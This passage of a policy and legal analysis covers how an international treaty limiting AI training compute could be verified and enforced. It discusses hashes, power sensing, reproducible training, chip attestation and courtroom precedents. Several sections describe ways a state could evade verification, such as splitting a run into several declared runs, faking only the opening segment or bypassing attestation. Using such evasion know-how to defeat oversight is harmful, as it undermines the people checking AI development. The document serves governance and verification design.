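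B could use the method to justify an inspection but not to prove a breach. If A's four runs took place one after another, the second step would add them up to 1.6×10^24 FLOP and put A on the list. It would also list a laboratory that had used the same compute to train four unrelated models in succession, because it adds up successive jobs without checking whether any weights passed between them. Inspectors would still have to find out which weights each run started from.

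## How logs, checkpoints and chip attestations can be checked

A's computers recorded which weights each run started from. Whether B can rely on that record depends on who made it and how easily A could have changed it. A training run can leave at least seven kinds of record:

| Record | Who makes it | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Independence from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | A's training software | How the model's errors shrank, step by step | That nobody edited the log | None |
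| Checkpoints | A's training software | Whether two models share an ancestor | When A saved them | None, but a consistent series is hard to invent |
| Job-scheduler records | Software that assigns chips to jobs | Which chips worked on a job, and for how long | What the job computed | None if A runs the data centre |
| Cloud bills | The company that rents out the chips | How many chip-hours the customer bought | What the customer did with them | Some, if A does not control the company |
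| Power data | The electricity company or B's sensors | When the chips were busy | Which model they trained | High if B owns the sensors |
| Chip registers | Counters inside each chip | The chip's load, temperature and energy use | What the chip computed | Low, because A's software reads them out |
| Attestations | The chip, with a built-in key | Which chip it is and what software it loaded | Where the chip is, or what other chips did | High if the key is safe and the chipmaker is honest |

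A controls its logs and checkpoints, which are the most informative of these records. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from independent measurements and to make a state's own records harder to falsify.

### Power readings from a single chip

B's electricity data cover whole sites, but a sensor on one chip's power supply can distinguish training from other work, because training draws current in a different pattern. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A monitoring program learned only the patterns of permitted activity, which was idling and inference (running a finished model). It then detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

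The program needs a recording of only permitted work for comparison. If the operator trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the program can later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would alert inspectors to the bad recording. The experiment also used a single chip and a model about 400 times smaller than A's.

Such a sensor could test a claim by A that some of its chips had been answering users' questions, but it would not identify the weights on a chip.

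### Hash commitments and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 64 characters. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, but changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A could use this to show that it had not rewritten its logs:

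1. At the end of each day of training, A hashes that day's log.
2. A sends the hash to someone outside its control, such as the treaty's secretariat. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents of the log.
3. The secretariat adds the date and time, signs the result digitally and keeps a copy.
4. When B complains, A hands over the log.
5. Experts hash the log and compare the result with the secretariat's copy. If the two match, nobody has changed the log since that date.

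The timestamp has to come from someone other than A. Otherwise A could rewrite the log after B's complaint, hash the new version and put an old date on it. The treaty should also allow only one hash for each log, or A could lodge hashes of several versions and later produce the most convenient version.

A matching hash does not show that the log was true when A made it. Suppose A's second run loaded the last checkpoint of the first, but A's software recorded that the run began with random weights. A could hash the false log that evening, and the hash would still match a year later. But with the hash committed, A would have to lie before it knew what B would allege or what other evidence would emerge. A can also delete the log, and nobody can recover it from the hash. What judges could infer from the deletion depends on their rules of evidence.

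Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that the developer commit to part of the record even earlier, by lodging hashes of the training data and settings before training starts. The developer does not yet know what weights the training will produce, so it cannot prepare a false history that leads to them. This is harder for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

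### Repeating parts of a run

Training is a computation, so inspectors can test a record of it by doing some of the computation again. Shavit's design combines this with hashes that the chips make themselves:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its basic built-in software) briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in other weights just beforehand.
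2. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores the hash where no other software can change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. In the second case, the chip can resume work only after the server has acknowledged the hash.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript.
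4. The inspectors visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The developer must produce a transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash.
5. In an isolated data centre that both sides trust, the inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They start from the earlier one, repeat the training with the recorded data, and see whether they arrive at the later one.

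One chip holds only part of a large model, but that part depends on the whole run so far, so a hash of it serves as a fingerprint of the run. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a fingerprint about once every ten days. At that rate, a chip would have a 70% chance of saving at least one during one of A's 12-day runs, and inspectors who checked three chips at a site would have a 97% chance of finding one.

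Inspectors do not have to repeat the whole run. If a share *p* of the segments between checkpoints is false and they repeat *k* segments chosen at random, their chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, applies the same formula to inference records and finds that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance if 0.1% of the records are false. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

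Repeating random segments works well against widespread cheating, but A would have to falsify very little. If the second run really continued the first, every segment of its transcript could be genuine except the opening one, in which the weights would have to go from random to well trained in a few steps. If the transcript had 1,000 segments, an inspector who repeated 100 of them at random would have only a 10% chance of choosing that one. Inspectors should therefore always repeat the opening segment.

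Shavit anticipates that a developer might cheat by reporting one long run as several short ones. The remedy is to require developers to generate each run's starting weights from a short number, called a seed, using a known random-number generator. Inspectors can then enter the seed and check whether the same weights come out. A could not find a seed that would produce weights already trained in another run. If the treaty had required seeds, checking each run's seed and opening segment would nearly settle whether A had passed weights between sites. These checks would not detect distillation.

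The work is affordable. Repeating 5% of all four runs would take about 8×10^22 FLOP, or 2.4 days at one of A's sites.

### Why repeated training gives slightly different results

Chips round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. It calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down both times. But it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. Real chips keep more digits, but they add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips or software versions group the numbers differently. The differences begin in the last digits and grow as training continues.

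On ordinary equipment, a repeated segment will therefore usually end in a checkpoint with a different hash, even if A was honest. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that such a mismatch "proves nothing". Inspectors must judge whether the two sets of weights are close enough, and the experts for A and B could disagree about how close is enough. Shavit notes that researchers have constructed false transcripts that passed an early version of this test. If A did not record how it generated its random starting weights, experts cannot repeat the run from the beginning, because a different start leads to different but equally valid weights, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains.

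Cankaya, who works at MIRI, recently found that inference on Nvidia chips almost always gives identical results under the same conditions. To reproduce a result, an inspector needs to know the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. With that information, a program running on ordinary processors predicted the chips' results down to the last bit. Cankaya did not test training, where some operations add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Developers such as DeepSeek already use versions of these operations that add numbers in a fixed order.

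Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made training exactly repeatable. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using software that fixes the order of every addition and every random choice. It published the data, a hash for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, even one with a different type of chip, and the result must match exactly. A tribunal would get a pass or a fail and would not have to decide how much mismatch to allow.

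With this method, training took about five times as long as with ordinary optimised software, or nearly seven times as long with a hash at every step, so each of A's 12-day runs would have taken roughly 60 to 80 days. The model was small, and training it took about 4×10^21 FLOP by the parameter-based formula, a hundredth of what one of A's runs used. A developer also has to choose this software before training begins, so the method could not help check runs that A had already finished.

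Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the data, so they might one day replace rerunning it. *OVIG* (2026) reports that they still require a lot of computation and are hard to use for large models.

### What a chip can attest

Hardware attestation produces evidence that A's software cannot simply rewrite. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the process for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. In simplified form, it works like this:

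1. Nvidia builds a secret identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its own hardware and firmware and creates a second key for signing reports. The identity key signs the public half of this second key.
3. An inspector sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs it. The random number shows that the report is new and not a copy of an old one.
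5. The inspector checks the report against the second key, the second key against the identity key, and the identity key against Nvidia's records.

Engineers call this sequence a chain of trust. The computer's main processor can sign a similar measurement of the software it loaded, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. An inspector can then tell what software the machine started with. Attestation does not show where the machine is, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). A report made today also does not show what the chip computed last year.

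The chips could help B only if they had signed records during the runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes certificates showing which code and data produced a model. A limited version of these certificates already exists. If the certificate for A's second run included a hash of its starting weights, and that hash matched the hash of the first run's last checkpoint, B would have proved the link between the runs. A mismatch would not clear A, because changing a single weight changes the hash. A might also withhold an unfavourable certificate, so the paper outlines a system in which the chip always keeps a complete set.

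The protections behind attestation have often failed. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have bypassed the hardware security of leading companies several times. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that Nvidia does not design its protections to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A could attempt such attacks because it keeps the chips in its own buildings. OVIG therefore calls attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary". Shavit proposes inspecting chips in person, since most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

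### The chipmaker's position

The chain of trust ends with the manufacturer, which is in some state's territory. If A is the United States, B has to trust that the American government has not made Nvidia approve firmware that gives false reports. If A is China and uses Nvidia chips, it may fear that the monitoring features also let the American government spy on it. Chips from the Chinese company Huawei would raise the same suspicions about the Chinese government.

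Nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Inspectors could take apart a sample, but that would not prove that the remaining chips were the same. Shavit recommends that chipmakers publish the design of the component that holds the keys, so that rival states can look for hidden functions.

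*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to avoid the need for a chip that both states trust. A device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world would hash all the traffic. Passive optical splitters would let both states see the hashes and record when they arrived. The inspected state could check that only hashes reached the inspectors, who could later ask for the data behind any hash.

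In the example case, such devices could have recorded a transfer of weights from one site to another. But A could also have carried the weights out on a disk, so the design assumes that guards or cameras watch the building. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they expect a working demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

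### Declared and undeclared runs

Everything so far concerns whether A described its declared runs truthfully. A treaty body would also want to know whether A carried out other runs that it never declared. Baker and colleagues divide the two questions into four tasks:

- Check that the declared runs took place as described.
- Check that those runs comply with the rules.
- Check that known data centres did no undeclared work.
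- Check that there are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will exploit the check that inspectors are worst at. The chance of catching it is therefore roughly the chance that this check succeeds, however good the others are.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that operators of known data centres account for all chip time. The operator lists what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of the list as they can, and the operator then shows that too little time remains for a forbidden run.

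A's declaration falls well short of this. Its runs kept each site busy for 12 days of a 30-day month, and the other 18 days were enough for 6.2×10^23 FLOP per site at 40% utilisation. The four sites together could have done 2.5×10^24 FLOP of undeclared training, two and a half times the limit. To rule out a forbidden run in that month, A would have to account for about three quarters of its total chip time. Over several months the required share would be larger, because unexplained time from each month could have gone into the same run.

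Inspectors also need to know which chips exist. Shavit proposes a directory that records each chip's owner from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few factories can make advanced chips. Inspectors could then draw random samples from the whole stock. Shavit estimates that they would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips within a month of its end. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. By the same formula, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many inspections. Even then, the method reliably catches only runs of about twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

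None of these checks covers chips outside the directory, a limit that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes for checks on chip use in general. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for a thousand sites like A's, and a single hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

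Such a site would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, because these sites need distinctive cooling equipment. Data centres a tenth of that size have cooling units that look like those on hospitals and supermarkets. This estimate comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a treaty with a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP could not rely on satellites to find every site capable of a training run above that limit.

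B's complaint does not depend on solving this problem, because it concerns four sites that A has declared. The problem would be more serious if A wanted to prove that it had complied with the whole treaty.

### Combining several layers of checks

Since each method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that could each work largely on their own:

- security features in the AI chips
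- devices that record traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If three independent layers each missed 30% of violations, less than 3% of violations would escape all three. Layers are less independent than they look if they share a weakness, for example if the same company made both the AI chips and the computers that check their records. Layers that rely on staff avoid that problem, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

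B already has evidence from two layers, the whistleblower's account and the electricity data. If the whistleblower says that weights moved to a second site on a certain day, and power use there rose a few hours later, the account and the data make each other more credible. A could reply that an employee who knew the schedule of four separate runs could have told the same story.

Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focus on two technical methods, one using the security features of existing AI chips and the other using new devices on the network. Both produce hashes of the code and data. Later, the state being checked supplies the original code and data to a neutral data centre, which tests them and releases only the results. The two states would build and guard this data centre together.

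Estimates differ on when these checks could be ready. Baker and colleagues think states could start the staff layers with little preparation, but expect determined states to get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build and install devices outside the chips after several months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to spread. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips would take up to two years to design and test. They stress that inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

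The estimate of several months seems optimistic for anything beyond a first installation, because the network device designed by Cankaya and colleagues would need to work at every site, under constant physical monitoring, against a government trying to defeat it.

New devices would come too late for A's four runs. Inspectors could still interview A's staff and repeat parts of the runs from saved checkpoints. If A had kept only the four finished models, inspectors would have no intermediate checkpoints to start from and could only compare the final weights.

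## Bringing technical records before judges

If A's logs and checkpoints survive and B can obtain them, an international court will almost certainly admit them as evidence. International cases go to professional judges, who usually admit whatever is relevant and decide at the end how much weight to give it. Courts with juries exclude a good deal of evidence, because jurors might give a dubious document too much weight. Karnavas, in *Defending in the age of open source digital user-generated evidence*, notes that the rules of international criminal courts contain only general principles on admitting evidence, and that trial judges normally add guidelines.

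The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which tried men accused of the 2005 bombing that killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri, had a low threshold for admitting evidence. Its judges could admit anything relevant that had some value as proof, and could exclude it if the need for a fair trial substantially outweighed that value. In the *Decision Admitting 12 Documents and a Witness' Statements Related to Hezbollah* (2017), they admitted speeches by the leader of Hezbollah that prosecution analysts had downloaded from websites. One defence team argued that the leader should testify. The judges replied that an analyst's statement was enough to show where the speeches came from, and put off deciding how much weight to give them.

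A's logs would easily pass such a test, so the two states would argue about weight instead. A file is authentic if it is what the party offering it says it is, and complete if nobody has removed anything. Lawyers support both claims with a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the file and what they did with it. A copy without that history can make a trial unfair. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* lists a Moldovan case in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the national courts had used an incomplete, possibly manipulated copy of a video and never obtained the original.

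### Rules and guidance on digital evidence

The International Court of Justice has no special rules for computer records. Its practice directions require a party that submits photographs or video to state their source, date and circumstances, which would apply to any satellite pictures B submitted of A's sites. After the written stage of a case, a party can submit a new document only if the other side consents or the Court allows it, so B could not count on introducing a log that it obtained late.

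In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the Court said it would treat material prepared specially for the case with caution, and would prefer evidence from the time of the events and from people with direct knowledge. It gave particular weight to statements that went against the interests of the state making them. Logs that A's software wrote during training would therefore count for more than a report that A's engineers wrote after B complained. A's declaration of 40% utilisation would be strong evidence against A, because a lower figure would have suited it better.

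Two guides deal with digital evidence in more detail, but neither binds a court. The human rights centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN's human rights office published one of them, the Berkeley Protocol, in 2020. According to *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court*, it covers how investigators should identify, collect, preserve, verify and analyse publicly available information. It would help B with satellite pictures and job advertisements, but not with A's logs, which were never public.

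The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) tell lawyers what to consider before submitting several kinds of digital evidence, including telephone records. They are based on selected judgments and case documents up to December 2021 and are not presented as comprehensive or as current best practice. No court had ruled on a training log by then, so a tribunal would have to reason from precedents about other records. The two closest concern a laboratory database and telephone records.

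### The Moscow laboratory data

In *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport had to decide whether Russian authorities had altered a database before handing it over. WADA sets the rules against doping in sport, and RUSADA applies them in Russia. After a scandal over state-backed doping, WADA readmitted RUSADA in September 2018 on condition that it obtain authentic data from the Moscow testing laboratory by the end of the year. Russian investigators controlled the laboratory, and RUSADA had no access to it.

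WADA's experts copied more than 23 terabytes of data there in January 2019. They then spent months reconstructing what had happened to the data in the preceding weeks:

- On 17 December 2018, the day WADA's first team travelled to Moscow, someone set the database server's clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 backups and overwrote empty disk space with zeros so that nobody could recover what had been there.
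- Between 1 and 9 January 2019, someone deleted 19,982 files and folders from the laboratory's computers.
- On 8 January, someone set the clock back again and replaced the database with an older version. When they tried to restore the correct date, they mixed up the day and the month and set the clock to 1 August 2019.
- On 16 January, while WADA's team was still in Moscow, someone wiped one disk of a second server and overwrote the free space on another.

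WADA could compare the data with a copy of the same database, covering 2012 to August 2015, that a whistleblower had given it in October 2017. Of the messages that laboratory staff had sent one another, three had different contents in the 2019 version, ten appeared only in that version, and 25 were missing from it. A July 2013 message that had read "Tim, we will soon be giving it" was replaced in the 2019 version by a long message in which a different employee described a scheme to take money from athletes. The changes made it look as if the former director who had exposed the doping had been extorting athletes.

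RUSADA's expert objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. WADA had also withheld two files from it because they might have identified a confidential witness. The arbitrators therefore looked first for proof in the Moscow data alone. Deleted files leave traces on a disk until something overwrites them, and WADA's experts had recovered old log entries that contained the original messages. The altered messages were also out of numerical order, and the database had stored the longer replacements in two pieces because they did not fit in the original space. Once this evidence had convinced the arbitrators, they accepted the whistleblower's copy as support for the remaining changes. When a lawyer asked RUSADA's expert for even a theoretical innocent explanation of the match between the copy and the recovered traces, he had none.

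RUSADA did not dispute most of the system administrator's actions, but called them routine maintenance. Russian experts had said that he deleted the backups to free up space, although the disk was about 93% empty. He had also said that the system was unstable, but a technical report that RUSADA itself submitted found no sign of instability. On the eve of the hearing, the arbitrators learned that he had pneumonia and could not testify. They received no medical evidence and gave his written statement very little weight.

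WADA had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard. The arbitrators found that its evidence met this standard and also the stricter Swiss law standard that RUSADA wanted. They did not have to decide who had altered the data, because RUSADA had promised a result and was responsible for it even though others controlled the laboratory.

The penalties were milder than WADA had asked for. The arbitrators halved the period from four years to two, exempted the Youth Olympics, and dropped a requirement that athletes prove they had no connection with the manipulation. They considered it disproportionate to severely restrict a new generation of athletes. In January 2021, RUSADA (2021) said it strongly disagreed with the findings on manipulation but would not challenge the award.

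B could use its whistleblower's account in the same way, to show experts where to look in A's records. It could then rest its case on what they found, without revealing the source. But B has no early copy of A's logs. WADA also had an easier claim to prove, because altering the data was itself the breach. If the training treaty required A to hand over authentic logs, B could prove a breach by showing that A had rewritten them, but it would still have to prove that the four runs were linked. The deletions in Moscow did hide some of the original cheating, and the arbitrators concluded that nobody would ever know how many athletes and officials had escaped detection.

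### Telephone records in the Hariri case

The main evidence in the Hariri case was genuine, but the judges had difficulty deciding what it proved. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2015), Lebanese telephone companies gave investigators the records of every mobile call and text message in the country from 2003 to 2010. These metadata showed which phones contacted each other, when, and through which mast, but not the content of the calls or messages.

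There were too many records for anyone to read directly, so the prosecution extracted tables of the calls made by particular phones. Defence lawyers challenged the transfer of the records and the use of the tables, but the appeal judges allowed the transfer. Phone company representatives testified about how their systems had produced the records. A party that made a new table could attach a memorandum explaining its method. In *Prosecutor v Ayyash et al* (2018), the judges relied on such a memorandum to admit a defence table over the prosecution's objection. Both sides could use the memorandum to check the table against the original records, and the prosecution had not pointed to any contradiction.

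A training treaty could copy this practice. Experts for B might turn millions of log entries into one graph of the model's errors, and A should be able to rebuild the graph from the same logs. Without a note on method, A could plausibly say that B's experts had left out the entries that helped A.

The prosecution then had to connect phones to people, because the attackers had not registered them in their own names. It combined subscriber details, witness statements and documents with location analysis. If a secret phone and a man's personal phone used the same masts hour after hour, he was probably carrying both. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors mapped the accused men's movements using data from more than 50 phones.

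The trial involved 297 witnesses and 3,135 exhibits and produced a judgment of 2,641 pages, according to UN News' *Justice served* (2023). In 2020 the trial judges convicted Salim Ayyash and acquitted three other men. Cyprus Mail's *Lebanon tribunal convicts another two men for 2005 Hariri bombing* (2022) reports that two years later the appeal judges convicted two of the three, Hassan Merhi and Hussein Oneissi, after finding that the trial judges had wrongly assessed the circumstantial evidence. Naharnet's *STL Reverses Acquittals of Merhi and Oneissi in Hariri Case* quotes the presiding judge, who pointed to a large number of contacts in the hours after the attack and to both men discarding their phones at the same time.

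Two groups of judges therefore drew opposite conclusions from records that both accepted as genuine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Lebanon's Frustrating Day of Judgment* notes that prosecutors had metadata but no recorded conversations or written instructions. Courthouse News reported that the presiding trial judge said there was no evidence that Hezbollah's leaders had taken part and no direct evidence of Syrian involvement.

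B's evidence has a similar gap. Suppose power use at each of A's second, third and fourth sites rose an hour after the previous site finished. The pattern would suggest that A had passed weights from one site to the next, but A may have had one team of engineers who could start only one run at a time.

B would also lack an advantage the prosecution had in the Lebanon case. The phone companies made their records for billing and had no stake in the trial, whereas A made its own logs.

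### Two copyright cases about training

National courts have already dealt with disputed facts about AI training, mostly in copyright cases. In the London case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to prove that some of the training took place there. Stability said it had used Amazon's computers in the United States.

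In December 2023 the judge refused to throw out Getty's training claim early, partly because Stability's documents might show more about where the work was done. They did not show enough, and Getty dropped the claim during the trial in June 2025, accepting that it had no evidence of training in Britain. It lost most of the remaining case that November. The judge then let Getty appeal on whether the model counts as an infringing copy, which does not depend on where the training happened.

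Getty failed on the question of where the training took place, although an English court can order a company to disclose its documents and punish it if it refuses. A training treaty would raise the same question, because each state answers for the runs on its own territory. A has admitted that all four runs took place at its sites. If it had said that the fourth took place on rented chips in another country, B might have been unable to disprove it.

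In *New York Times v OpenAI*, the question is which articles OpenAI used to train its models. OpenAI let the newspapers' experts search its training data on two virtual machines, simulated computers that OpenAI set up and controlled, rather than handing the data over. In November 2024 the newspapers' lawyers told the court in New York that OpenAI's engineers had erased a week's worth of the experts' search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the experts could no longer tell where the copied articles had gone. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

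The two sides also fought over records of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wanted to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, to protect users' privacy. In January 2026 the district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over the whole sample with personal details removed. A might likewise offer to search its own logs for links between the runs. B should refuse, because accepting would let A choose what the judges saw.

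### When data may not leave the building

The MIRI draft would make B's position harder than the newspapers', because it forbids inspectors from taking data out of a facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information, which is a good reason for such a rule, but the rule could also keep the best evidence from a judge. An inspector might see that the second run's opening checkpoint matches the first run's last checkpoint, but be unable to take a copy. A could say that the inspector had misread the file, then delete it.

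A small exception would help by letting inspectors take away a hash of each important file, so that A could not replace the file unnoticed. Inspectors could also leave a copy of the file in a sealed container in A's building, as nuclear inspectors do with equipment they want to find untouched on their next visit. A broken seal would itself be evidence.

The tribunal would still need someone to examine the files. In a sealed inspection, a few inspectors study them in a closed room on a computer with no outside connection and take out only their conclusions. The experience in New York suggests that A's staff should not run that computer. The inspectors also need a protected place to save their work, since an accident could otherwise destroy weeks of it.

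The examiners could be experts accepted by both A and B, or chosen by the tribunal if the two states could not agree. The International Court of Justice used experts in its first case, *Corfu Channel*, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in 1946. The naval officers it sent to the Albanian coast ran tests and concluded that lookouts would have noticed ships laying mines, and the Court held that Albania must have known about the mines. Experts in A's case could answer equally narrow questions, such as whether the second run began with random weights. A one-word answer would give away almost none of A's secrets. But B would have to accept the answer without seeing the file, and would find it hard to challenge a mistake.

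The safest arrangement begins before there is any dispute. A would lodge copies of the first and last checkpoints of each run with a neutral custodian, who would open them only if a tribunal ordered it. For models of 70 billion parameters, the amount of data would be modest:

4 runs × 2 checkpoints × 140 gigabytes = 1,120 gigabytes

That fits on one ordinary disk and is about a twentieth of what WADA copied in Moscow. A would worry about theft, so it could encrypt the copies and split the key between itself and the custodian. It could then refuse to supply its half of the key, but the judges would know the evidence existed and that A was keeping it from them. The copies would also commit A to one version of its records before it knew what B would allege, as hashes lodged early would.

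### Intelligence that a state will not reveal

B also has secrets to protect. Suppose it intercepted a message in which one of A's engineers tells another that the weights have arrived. If B showed the message to the tribunal, A would learn which of its channels B could read. If B only described it, A could not check the translation, the date or the rest of the conversation.

The International Criminal Court faced this problem in its first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Prosecutors had obtained more than 200 documents, mostly from the UN, on condition of confidentiality. Some might have helped the defence, but the prosecutors could not show them even to the judges. In June 2008 the judges halted the case because a fair trial was impossible, and the trial began only in January 2009, after they had seen the documents. B's files could likewise contain evidence that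 helps A, such as a second message saying that the weights were for a backup.

Some national courts appoint a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret evidence and challenges it on behalf of the accused, but may not discuss it with the accused after seeing it. This arrangement suits individuals better than states. An accused state is unlikely to trust a lawyer cleared by its accuser's intelligence service, and a lawyer who cannot ask that state's engineers about a log entry may miss an innocent explanation.

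Secret evidence is more useful as a lead. B could privately tell the treaty's technical body which day and which site to look at, and the body could then request the relevant log under its own powers. The judges would see only the log. This works if A still has the log and the treaty lets the body ask for it. Using secret evidence as a lead did not resolve the dispute when the International Atomic Energy Agency questioned Iran about documents from other states that suggested past work on nuclear weapons. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained in 2008 that it had not received copies. The agency asked the states that supplied them for permission to share more.

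If the intercepted message is B's only proof of a link, B has to choose between revealing its source and losing the case. It might reasonably prefer to lose if the same source could warn it of a much larger training run next year.

### When withheld checkpoints count against A

An international court can ask a state for a document but cannot seize it. The statute of the International Court of Justice requires the Court to take "formal note" of a refusal. The Court may then draw an adverse inference, concluding that the document would have hurt the party that withheld it.

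The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to draw adverse inferences when a state withholds evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal. In the Bosnian genocide case, Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes. The Court did not order it to produce the full text, and Bosnia lost on most of its claims. Trade judges have gone a little further. After Canada refused to give a World Trade Organization panel details of an aircraft financing deal, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 1999 that panels may draw adverse inferences from such refusals. It said it might well have drawn one itself, but it did not overturn the panel's decision not to.

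*Corfu Channel* also contains a principle that would help B. Albania alone controlled its waters, so the Court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, as long as that evidence left no reasonable doubt. A has the same exclusive control over its data centres, so B could use the principle even if the judges refused to draw an inference from the missing files.

The lawyer Jeremy Sharpe studied the practice of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and described in 2006 when arbitrators are justified in drawing an inference. Applied to A's checkpoints, his conditions are roughly these:

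- B has produced all the evidence it can get, and that evidence already makes a link between the runs plausible.
- A has the checkpoints or could obtain them.
- The inference matches what the missing file would show. The opening checkpoint of the second run could show that the run started from trained weights, but not that A planned all four runs together.
- A knew, or should have known, that it had to produce the file.

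B's electricity data would probably not be enough to meet the first condition, since A admits that the sites were busy. They might be enough if a whistleblower could also say when the weights moved. The last condition depends on the treaty, because developers routinely delete checkpoints. A treaty that required states to keep the first and last checkpoint of every large run for several years would make a missing file much harder to excuse.

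The reason for the gap matters as much as the gap itself:

| What A did with the checkpoint | How far it should count against A |
|---|---|
| Deleted it as a matter of routine, with no duty to keep it | Hardly at all |
| Deleted it before the complaint, although the treaty required A to keep it | Somewhat, and more if A kept similar files |
| Deleted it after B's complaint | Strongly |
| Kept it, but offered it only to agreed experts | Not at all |
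| Kept it, and refused to show it even to agreed experts | Strongly |

A sealed inspection protects A's secrets, which removes its best excuse for withholding evidence. A can plausibly refuse to give B the weights of a valuable model, but it would find it harder to justify keeping them from three experts in a closed room. Likewise, if B refuses to show an intercepted message even to the judges in private, they should give B's description of it little or no weight.

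Even a strong inference may not decide the case. Suppose the four runs took place one after another, and A produces the opening checkpoints of the first and second, which both contain random weights, but withholds those of the third and fourth. B needs three linked runs to pass the limit, so the judges would have to infer that the third run continued one of the first two and that the fourth continued the third. If A could explain the loss of either missing file, for example with a repair record for a failed disk that predates the complaint, B could no longer prove a chain of three by inference alone.

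## Presumptions that shift the burden of proof

If A could explain the loss of one checkpoint, B's case might fail, even though A was in charge of the file. A treaty could reverse that result with a presumption, a rule that requires judges to treat one fact as proved once another has been proved. B would prove a fact it can learn from outside, such as the combined size of the four runs. The judges would then treat the runs as linked unless A showed otherwise, so the missing file would hurt A's case instead of B's.

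The main argument for such a rule is that A holds the evidence. A presumption also gives A a reason to keep good records, which it will need if anyone complains. Unlike an adverse inference, which judges may or may not draw from a refusal, a presumption is in the treaty before training starts.

### The parts of a presumption clause

A complete clause settles four things:

- the trigger, which is the fact that the accuser must prove
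- the presumed fact, which the judges then accept without direct proof
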